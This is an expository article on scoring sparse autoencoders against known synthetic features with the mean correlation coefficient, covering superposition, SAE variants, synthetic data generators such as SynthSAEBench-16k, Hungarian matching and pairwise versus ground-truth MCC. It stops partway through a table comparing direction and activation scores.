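# Scoring sparse autoencoders against known synthetic features with the mean correlation coefficient

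## Sparse autoencoders and why their features are hard to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part should stand for one concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE has found the right ones. Instead, they build artificial activity from concepts they chose, train an SAE on it, and measure how well the SAE recovers those concepts. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average similarity between the directions the SAE learned and the directions the researchers put in, after the best one-to-one pairing of the two.

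### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons, so each activation vector had 512 numbers, one per neuron. One can picture such a vector as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

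Reading such a list one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work. For example, one neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, while a unit that stands for only one concept is called monosemantic.

A direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, often makes a better unit than a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall a well-known result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". Gender seems to have a direction of its own, and so does royalty. If concepts in general work like this, an activation vector $a$ is a weighted sum of concept directions:

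$$a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of concept $i$, $c_i$ is the strength of that concept in the current input (zero for most concepts most of the time), and $b$ is a constant offset. When an experimenter makes the data and therefore knows the $d_i$, each $d_i$ is a true feature.

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It is unproven, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single straight direction. SAEs and the synthetic data used to test them still rely on the assumption.

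### More concepts than dimensions

In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that uses more concepts than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

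Superposition causes interference, so when one concept is present, the others look slightly present too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with three colours that share two dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the interference for three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Suppose only red is present, with strength 1. A reading along the red direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −½ each. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the right answer. But if all three colours are equally present, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can tell that input from an empty one.

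Superposition works when few concepts are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

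Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concept directions at right angles, both turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though the directions do not overlap. Superposition depends on the angle between concept directions, so a score for an SAE also has to compare directions.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

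If activations really are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, one can try to recover the list. An SAE does this with a single hidden layer, normally wider than the activation vector. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, an encoder turns the activation $a$ into a list $f$ of hidden values, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat a$:

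$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a variant of it. Each hidden unit is called a latent. A latent is active on an input, or fires, when its value in $f$ is above zero. Each latent has a corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its atom, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The atoms together form the dictionary.

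A latent can fire on the wrong inputs even when its atom points in the right direction. The MCC used in later sections compares atoms.

Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many latents. Some designs add the third to revive dead latents, which no longer fire.

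Two numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

It equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. An SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct the input more closely, so improving one of the two numbers tends to worsen the other.

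Most types of SAE differ in how they keep L0 low. The L1 SAE penalises the sum of the latents' values, which, unlike a plain count, has a usable gradient. But the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should fire, which harms the reconstruction (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. The JumpReLU SAE, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes every value below it, and penalises L0 itself.

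*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Matryoshka SAE, whose latents form nested groups. Each group has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents, which pushes general concepts into the smallest group. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents iteratively instead of with an encoder matrix. At each of $k$ steps, it finds the atom that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts that atom's contribution.

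At best, the latents are much cleaner than neurons. Bricken and colleagues examined one that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. This is a fair example of a monosemantic latent, but it is not the only latent for Arabic script. It misses some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different Arabic-script latent fires in exactly those places.

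### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Explained variance at a given L0 is easy to compute without knowing the true features, but it can't show whether an SAE has found them, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case in a footnote. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could fill the space with atoms and reconstruct every input perfectly while being "completely structure-less".

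Sparsity can favor the wrong features even in a dictionary with only two latents. Suppose a network has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "golden retriever", and each has strength 1 whenever its concept is present. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the data contain two kinds of activation: the dog direction alone, and the sum of both directions. A dictionary made of the two true features reconstructs both kinds exactly, with one active latent for an ordinary dog and two for a retriever. If we replace the retriever feature with a direction halfway between the two, the new dictionary also reconstructs everything exactly, but it needs only one active latent each time, so its L0 is lower. Its L1 penalty is also lower, because on a retriever the latent values sum to about 1.41 instead of 2.

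So the wrong dictionary is sparser and explains the same amount of variance, although one of its two atoms is 45 degrees away from the feature it should match. The example is artificial, but the mechanism is real, and Shi and colleagues describe it under the name absorption. Using one latent for a combination of properties is sparser than using a latent for each, so a specific latent can replace a general one in some contexts.

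There is, however, a mathematical reason to expect an SAE to find true features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem from dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs come. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ atoms, and that no two different combinations of at most $k$ atoms give the same activation. Then there is a set of combinations for which any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the resulting activations exactly must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their atoms.

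The theorem is also hard to use. For a dictionary of $n$ atoms, the set in the theorem has $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ members, which is 940,800 for 16 atoms with three active. SAEs on language models leave some reconstruction error, nobody knows the right $k$, and the text determines which concepts occur together. In the dog example, a retriever that was not a dog would expose the wrong dictionary, but no such retriever exists. Shi and colleagues also report an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

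Experiments also give some reason for concern. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard SAEs with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, shared as little as 30% of their features. Both SAEs could still be correct if the network holds far more concepts than an SAE has latents, since each run could find a different selection of real concepts. But researchers can't tell from explained variance whether this happened or whether an SAE learned the wrong features.

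Another weakness of squared error is that it weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, even though the network may hardly use that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Changing the activations along that direction barely affected the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE whose training also took account of the model's output had two latents there.

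### What researchers measure on real models

Since reconstruction is not enough, researchers also test the latents themselves, often by probing. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single latent predicted each answer. Probing takes little compute, but it assumes that the chosen questions match concepts the model represents, which Gao and colleagues call a major limitation. A latent can also predict a property well without being the direction the network uses to represent it.

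The other common test relies on automatic descriptions. A language model reads the passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses it to predict where else the latent will fire. A good score shows that the description predicts the firing, but the description can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well even though it was far too broad.

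Such scores may depend little on the atoms that the SAE has learned. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept its atoms close to those values, and trained the rest on real activations. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent. The unconstrained parts did learn something, so these SAEs were still partly trained. One test, which required control over a specific behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model, clearly separated SAEs with frozen decoders from trained ones. But a score that hardly changes when the atoms are close to random is poor evidence that the atoms are correct.

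Bricken and colleagues had the same difficulty three years earlier. They spent some time looking for a single satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none. They describe practicing on toy models, where they knew the correct answer, as crucial to their early progress.

In work on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the feature directions, draws a random strength for each, and adds the scaled directions together to make artificial activation vectors. The experimenter trains an SAE on these vectors alone, then measures the angle between each atom and the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a minimum test because synthetic data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. An SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, where the hypothesis may not hold.

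## Synthetic data with known features

Most synthetic data sets use the formula from the previous section, $a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$, and differ in how the experimenter picks the directions $d_i$ and the strengths $c_i$.

### Making one activation

The experimenter first draws $N$ directions in a space with fewer than $N$ dimensions, so that the data contain superposition. The experimenter usually samples each vector's coordinates from a normal distribution and then divides the vector by its length, which gives a unit vector in a random direction. The directions and the offset $b$ stay the same for the whole data set.

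Everything else is generated anew for each activation. A random draw decides which features fire. In the simplest version, feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A second draw gives each firing feature a strength, and the rest get zero. The formula then gives the activation.

Take three features in two dimensions, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with $b=0$. Suppose that $d_1$ stays silent, $d_2$ fires with strength 2, and $d_3$ fires with strength 1. Then

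$$a = 0\cdot(1,0) + 2\cdot(0,1) + 1\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.6,\,2.8).$$

The SAE gets only the two numbers 0.6 and 2.8, while the experimenter also keeps a record of which features fired.

### When the data determine the features

We can't identify the features behind an activation from that activation alone. The same three directions also produce (0.6, 2.8) with strengths (0.6, 2.8, 0), so even someone who knows the directions can't tell whether $d_3$ fired. A dictionary with a single feature along (0.21, 0.98) also produces it, at strength 2.86.

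Many activations together can identify the features much better than one can, provided that few features fire at a time. If only one of the three features fires at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays from the origin, and each ray gives the direction of a feature. *Explaining “Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders”* (2023), a guide to an experiment described below, has a puzzle in which two features fire at once. The three features are at right angles in three dimensions, so the activations fall on three planes, one for each pair of features. A solver can find the planes from the points, and any two of the planes meet along one of the features. This doesn't work in the two-dimensional example, because every pair of features spans the whole plane.

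The spark condition separates these cases. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_i$, and call a list of strengths $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries differ from zero. $D$ satisfies the spark condition at level $k$ if, for any two $k$-sparse lists $c$ and $c'$,

$$Dc = Dc' \;\Rightarrow\; c = c'.$$

Two $k$-sparse lists differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the condition holds exactly when no column is a weighted sum of up to $2k-1$ others, which is easier to check. With more features than dimensions, $2k$ therefore can't exceed the number of dimensions. If it doesn't, random directions almost surely satisfy the condition. The three directions in the plane satisfy it at $k=1$ but not at $k=2$.

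The spark condition is one of the assumptions of the uniqueness theorem from the previous section. If two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ meet all of them, the theorem's conclusion is

$$D' = D\,P\,\Lambda ,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ multiplies each column by some number other than zero. That number can be negative, so an arrow may come out reversed. A fair score for an SAE has to ignore order, length and sign for this reason.

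Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE comes close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Keeping the $k$ largest values makes the latents $k$-sparse, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, that decoding a $k$-sparse list and encoding the result returns the same list, or $E(Dc)=c$, where $E$ is the encoder. The spark condition follows because if $Dc=Dc'$, applying $E$ to both sides gives $c=c'$.

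But the training loss compares each activation with its reconstruction. This is the round trip in the other direction, and an SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly from the wrong latents. In the example above, (0.6, 2.8, 0) decodes to exactly the right activation, although the features that fired were $d_2$ and $d_3$. Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem only guarantees that no second dictionary fits, so training could still stop at a dictionary that doesn't fit.

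The theorem also requires certain combinations of features in the data, and this requirement is easy to break. A reader of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) objected that its training data contained no information about which directions the experimenters had started from. The toy model has four features, $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and one $x$ fires together with one $y$. The objection is right when the two always have equal strength. Adding any vector $v$ to both $x$ features and subtracting it from both $y$ features then leaves every sum $x_i+y_j$ unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries fit the data, and more samples won't help. The objection is weaker when the two strengths vary independently, because the activations made from $x_2$ and $y_1$ then fill one plane, those made from $x_2$ and $y_2$ fill another, and the two planes meet along $x_2$.

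### The Conjecture data set

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether a plain L1 SAE finds the true features. They thought it might reconstruct the activations well but learn the wrong directions. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* uses a data set with 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. The SAE recovered the features, which slightly surprised the researchers.

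The researchers wanted some features to be more common than others, and some to fire together, as they expected of concepts in a real network. To set the firing probabilities, they drew one number per feature from a normal distribution, with random correlations between the features. They replaced each number with the fraction of the normal distribution below it, so 0 became 0.5 and 1 became 0.84. They then multiplied these values by a factor that shrinks exponentially along the list of features, which makes later features rarer, and rescaled the results so that five features fire on average. They tossed a biased coin for each feature to decide whether it fired, and gave each one that did a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. *Explaining “Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders”* points out that five is only an average, so no fixed $k$ describes these data exactly.

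Readers found several weaknesses in this recipe. One noticed that it correlates the features' probabilities of firing but tosses each feature's coin independently. If each activation gets its own probabilities, some correlation survives, but not much. The correlation is strongest when the normal draws for two features, which have the usual variance of one, always agree. Each feature's probability is then a constant times the same number $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of $u^2$ is 1/3, while the square of the average of $u$ is 1/4, so the two features fire together only a third more often than independent features would.

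Other readers thought that two features per dimension made the problem too easy, or saw no reason why all features should share one range of strengths. Another objection was that the experimenters had drawn the feature directions at random, whereas in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues a network learns how to pack its features together. After comments by Tom Lieberum and Ryan Greenblatt, Sharkey wrote that he had become less confident in the method. He thought the data might lose some "naturalness", though he didn't know whether this mattered for his experiments.

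Using random directions probably makes little difference to the size of the overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that, at the widths of practical networks, even the best arrangement of directions leaves almost as much overlap between near neighbours as a random one. But in a trained network, the angles might also depend on which features fire together, and random directions can't reproduce that.

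Conjecture listed other ways its synthetic data might fall short. Real activations may contain noise, and a real feature may be spread over a range of directions. The layer Conjecture studied in a small language model has mostly positive activations, while random directions have as many negative coordinates as positive ones. Conjecture had not tried different levels of correlation, and its rare features were perhaps not rare enough. The original code was proprietary, so *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) repeated the toy experiments and published code for others to extend.

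### Small toys

Many later experiments used much smaller data sets, each suited to one question. Song and colleagues wanted to test the uniqueness theorem, so they stayed close to its assumptions. They drew 16 features in 8 dimensions from a normal distribution. For each of 50,000 activations, they picked three features at random and gave them independent, normally distributed strengths. The data had no rare features, correlations or hierarchies. The SAE had 16 latents, and the TopK version used the correct $k$ of 3. Since $2k=6$ is less than 8, random directions satisfy the spark condition.

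Even here the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires 940,800 combinations, nearly 19 times the size of the data set. Recovery may still be possible, since the theorem gives a sufficient number of samples and fewer may be enough. But when a TopK SAE does well on this toy example, the theorem alone can't explain the result.

A small toy data set can still be hard. This toy and the Conjecture data both have two features per dimension, but the toy's features interfere with each other far more. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For random directions in $m$ dimensions, its typical size is about $1/\sqrt m$, with a random sign. If $K$ features are active, their effects on the reading along an inactive feature partly cancel, and the typical false reading is about $\sqrt{K/m}$ times the strength of one feature. The table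 applies this estimate to the two data sets and to SynthSAEBench-16k, which the rest of this section describes.

| Data set | Features | Dimensions | Active on average | Typical cosine similarity to the nearest other feature | Typical false reading, relative to one feature's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
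| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The number of features per dimension, which worried Conjecture's readers, is a poor guide to how crowded the data are. The number of dimensions and the number of active features matter more.

### SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nearly every paper on a new type of SAE builds its own toy model, which makes the results hard to compare. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, provides an adjustable generator and a standard version with fixed settings, SynthSAEBench-16k. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. This size is a compromise between scale and speed. On one H100 GPU, the generator makes about 300,000 activations a second at this size, but only 7,000 with a million features.

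The features start as random directions, and 100 optimisation steps then push overlapping pairs apart. After this, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. For random directions, they approximate the overlap as $\sqrt{\ln N / m}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of dimensions. This formula is better for showing the trend than the exact value, since it gives 0.11 here instead of 0.15. The overlap it predicts halves when the number of dimensions quadruples and rises only modestly when there are a hundred times as many features.

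The features also differ greatly in how often they fire. Their probabilities follow a Zipf-like law, $p_i \propto i^{-0.5}$, scaled so that the most common feature should fire on 40% of activations, the hundredth on about 4%, and the rarest on one in 2,000. This imitates natural data, in which a few concepts are common and most are rare. Song and colleagues show the same pattern in a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The imbalance makes the SAE's task harder, because common features dominate the reconstruction error and rare ones provide few examples. With the recommended 200 million training samples, though, even the rarest feature should fire about 100,000 times.

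#### Features that fire together

Concepts that occur together in text should also fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature, with correlations between the features, and let feature $i$ fire when its number exceeds a threshold:

$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \qquad \text{otherwise } z_i = 0 .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. A feature with $p_i=0.4$ has a threshold of 0.25, and one with $p_i=0.0005$ has a threshold of 3.29. A feature fires whenever its number exceeds its threshold, with no further random draw, so two features with the same threshold and perfectly correlated numbers would always fire together. This removes the weakness a reader found in the Conjecture recipe.

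To correlate the features, the generator draws 25 shared random numbers for each activation and gives every feature its own fixed, random weight on each of them. This avoids a full table of correlations between 16,384 features, which would have 268 million entries. Each shared number acts like a topic that makes some features more likely and others less likely. $g_i$ is the weighted sum of the shared numbers plus independent noise.

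At the standard setting, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. The threshold magnifies the effect of this small correlation for rare features. If two features each fire on 1% of activations and their numbers have a correlation of +0.05, they fire together about 40% more often than they would if the numbers were independent.

#### Feature trees

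The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, to imitate concepts that contain narrower concepts. Each tree has one root feature with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Only one child of a given parent can fire at a time, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. If several would fire, the generator picks one at random. It also multiplies the child's strength by the parent's current strength divided by the parent's average strength, so "golden retriever" fires more strongly when "dog" does. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

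These rules silence many features that would otherwise have fired, so the generator raises the children's probabilities beforehand. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of activations and each of its four children should fire on 5%. The first correction divides the child's target rate by the parent's probability, which gives each child a 25% chance. If the draws are independent, the exclusion rule then leaves each child firing on about 3.4% of activations. A second correction, for competition between siblings, raises the chance to about 44% and the final firing rate to 4.5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the compensation is approximate.

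The trees also make the true features ambiguous, as in the previous section's example of dogs and golden retrievers, but here the wrong dictionary works even though the strengths vary. Let $p$ be the direction of a parent and $c$ that of its child, and suppose that they fire with strengths 5 and 4. The result can be written in two ways:

$$5p + 4c \;=\; 3p + 2\,(p+2c).$$

A dictionary that replaces $c$ with the direction of $p+2c$ gets that feature wrong by about 27 degrees, but it still reconstructs this activation exactly with the same number of active latents. This holds whenever the child is at most twice as strong as the parent, which is nearly always true at the standard settings. More data can't reveal the error, because the child never fires without the parent.

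Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute imperfect recovery to the architecture and training of current SAEs, since the linear representation hypothesis holds in these data by construction. That is only part of the explanation for features in the trees, because exact reconstruction and a low L0 do not single out the true child. An SAE needs another criterion to find it, such as the one imposed by the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE. These groups reward a parent latent for reconstructing as much as it can without its children, which favours 5 over 3 for $p$.

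#### Strengths and the recommended width

When a feature fires, its strength comes from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The average strength falls evenly from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest. The spread differs from feature to feature and is typically about 0.5. Most features are clearly on or off, whereas in the Conjecture data a strength close to zero was as likely as any other. The offset $b$ is a vector of length 0.5 in a random direction.

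On average, 34 features are active. Adding 34 vectors of length 4.5, nearly at right angles to each other, gives a vector of length $\sqrt{34}\times 4.5\approx 26$. The average length in the data is 28, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on these data, one for every four true features. This imitates the usual situation with a language model, which they assume has more features than any SAE has latents. The uniqueness theorem then no longer applies, because it covers only dictionaries of equal size that reconstruct the data exactly. An SAE that is too narrow can often reach a lower reconstruction error when one latent represents a mixture of features. Of the 34 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count about 25 among the 4,096 most common. An SAE that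 learned exactly those 4,096 directions would still have no latent for the other roughly nine.

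## The mean correlation coefficient and the scores close to it

After training an SAE on synthetic data, the experimenter has two lists of directions, the SAE's atoms and the true features, and wants one number for how well they agree. The lists are in different orders and often have different lengths. MCC handles this by pairing atoms with features one to one.

### Origin in independent component analysis

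The mean correlation coefficient comes from independent component analysis, which tries to recover several signals from recordings that mix them, such as separate voices from microphones that each pick up everyone in the room. A method may return the voices in any order and at any volume, so the first recovered signal may not correspond to the first original. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) calculates the correlation of every recovered signal with every original one, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation, and reports that average.

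They used the score in two ways, both of which also appear in work on SAEs. In simulations, they made five signals, mixed them with a random neural network, and compared the recovered signals with the originals. The original signals in real images are unknown, so there they trained the same model from 20 random starting points and compared the results with each other. A consistently high score then means that the starting point has little effect on the result.

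O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) applied MCC to SAEs in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same formula to compare the latents' values with the true strengths and the atoms with the true directions. Song and colleagues kept only the comparison of directions, which they measured by cosine similarity, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted this version. It is still called a correlation coefficient, although it involves no correlation across samples.

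### The formula

Let $w_1,\dots,w_L$ be the atoms of an SAE and $d_1,\dots,d_N$ the true features. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}(W,D)=\frac1n\,\max_{M}\sum_{(j,i)\in M}\frac{|\langle w_j,d_i\rangle|}{\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert},\qquad n=\min(L,N),$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of $n$ atoms with $n$ features. The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so MCC lies between 0 and 1.

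The uniqueness theorem from the previous section does not fix the order, length or sign of the atoms, and the formula ignores all three. Swapping two latents together with their atoms, or doubling an atom's length while halving the value of its latent, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. It is less clear whether two atoms pointing in opposite directions should count as a match, and the end of this section returns to that question.

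Khemakhem and colleagues also report an even more lenient version, in which they first fit a linear map from one set of signals to the other. This is reasonable if a classifier will use the signals, because a classifier can undo the mixing itself. But it would defeat the purpose of an SAE, which is for each atom to stand for one concept without further unmixing, because a linear map can turn a set of clean directions into mixtures of them.

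Cosine similarity drops only slightly for small errors in direction. An atom that is 10 degrees off has a similarity of 0.98, and one that is 45 degrees off has 0.71. The wrong dictionary for dogs and golden retrievers, in which one atom was exact and the other 45 degrees off, has an MCC of 0.85, so a dictionary can score fairly high with half of its atoms wrong.

MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so unmatched items don't lower the score. For example, an SAE with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench-16k leaves 12,288 features unmatched without penalty. Even an SAE with a single atom scores 1 if that atom has exactly the same direction as a feature.

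### Finding the best pairing

Suppose that two atoms have the following absolute cosine similarities to two features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Atom 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Greedy matching starts with the largest number in the table, 0.90, and pairs atom 1 with feature 1. That leaves atom 2 with feature 2, at 0.10, so the average is 0.50. Pairing atom 1 with feature 2 (0.80) and atom 2 with feature 1 (0.85) raises the average to 0.825, which is the MCC. Matching each atom to its nearest feature, with repeats allowed, gives an average of 0.875, but matches both atoms to feature 1.

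Such a conflict can only arise when the true features overlap. These four numbers are possible only if the two features have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5. That is far above the 0.15 typical of nearest neighbours in SynthSAEBench-16k, but it is not unusual in a toy setup with 16 features in 8 dimensions.

Trying every pairing is hopeless even for small dictionaries, since 16 atoms and 16 features allow about 21 trillion of them. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. It works with mismatches, here one minus the similarity, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total. In the example, the mismatches are 0.10 and 0.20 for atom 1, and 0.15 and 0.90 for atom 2. The algorithm subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, and then the smallest number in each column from that column:

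$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.20\\0.15&0.90\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

These subtractions can't change which pairing is best, because every pairing uses each row and each column exactly once. In the last table, pairing atom 1 with feature 2 and atom 2 with feature 1 uses only zeros, and no pairing can do better. In larger tables, the first subtractions often don't produce enough zeros for such a pairing, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there are enough.

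The calculation's running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes it take about eight times as long. For two dictionaries of 65,536 atoms each, it took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *Position*. That is practical once at the end of training, but not every few minutes during it.

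O'Neill and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm when the two lists have the same length and a greedy approximation when they don't. A greedy pairing always reaches at least half of the best total, because each pair it picks blocks at most two pairs of the best pairing, and neither of those is more similar than the pair it picked. That guarantee still allows large losses, such as the drop from 0.825 to 0.50. The approximation can be avoided by padding the shorter list with dummy items that have zero similarity to everything. Two papers that both report "MCC" for an SAE of the wrong width may therefore have calculated slightly different quantities.

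### Ground-truth and pairwise MCC

Song and colleagues derive two scores from the formula. Ground-truth MCC compares a learned dictionary $W$ with the true features $D$, and pairwise MCC compares it with a dictionary $W'$ from a second training run that differs only in its random seed:

$$\text{GT-MCC}(W)=\mathrm{MCC}(W,D),\qquad \text{PW-MCC}(W,W')=\mathrm{MCC}(W,W').$$

In the pairwise case, both dictionaries have $L$ atoms, so $n=L$ and every atom is matched. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs, so five runs give ten comparisons. Pairwise MCC doesn't require the true features, so researchers can also calculate it for SAEs on language models.

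It would be convenient if pairwise MCC were an estimate of ground-truth MCC, but the relation between them depends on the errors. Take an atom $w$ from one run and its counterpart $w'$ from the other, both of length one and both with similarity $s$ to the same true feature $d$. Each is a mixture of $d$ and an error direction at right angles to it, $e$ or $e'$:

$$w=s\,d+\sqrt{1-s^2}\;e,\qquad w'=s\,d+\sqrt{1-s^2}\;e'.$$

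The similarity of the two atoms is then

$$\langle w,w'\rangle=s^2+(1-s^2)\,\langle e,e'\rangle .$$

If the two runs make unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space, the last term is close to zero, so atoms that match their features at 0.9 match each other at only about 0.81. If both runs make the same error, the atoms match each other perfectly, whatever $s$ is. Two SAEs that learn the wrong dictionary for dogs and retrievers have a pairwise MCC of 1 and a ground-truth MCC of 0.85.

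Separate runs are likely to share errors that have a systematic cause, such as a sparsity penalty that favours mixtures. A low pairwise MCC therefore shows that at least one run has missed some features or learned different ones, while a high MCC is weaker evidence that the runs have recovered the true features. Song and colleagues make the related point that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful even when the dictionary behind them is highly consistent.

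### Directions or activations

The older version of MCC, from independent component analysis, compares values over many inputs. For an SAE, it uses $|r_{ji}|$ in place of the cosine similarity, where $r_{ji}$ is the Pearson correlation between the value of latent $j$ and the strength of feature $i$. The pairing and the averaging stay the same. The cosine similarity depends only on the decoder, so only the correlation version tests what the encoder does with each input.

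The dictionary for dogs and retrievers shows how much they can differ. Its first latent, whose atom is exact, fires only on dogs that are not retrievers, and its second, whose atom is 45 degrees off, fires only on retrievers. Suppose 20% of inputs contain a dog and a quarter of these dogs are retrievers.

| | Cosine similarity of atom and feature | Correlation of latent and feature |
|---|---|---|
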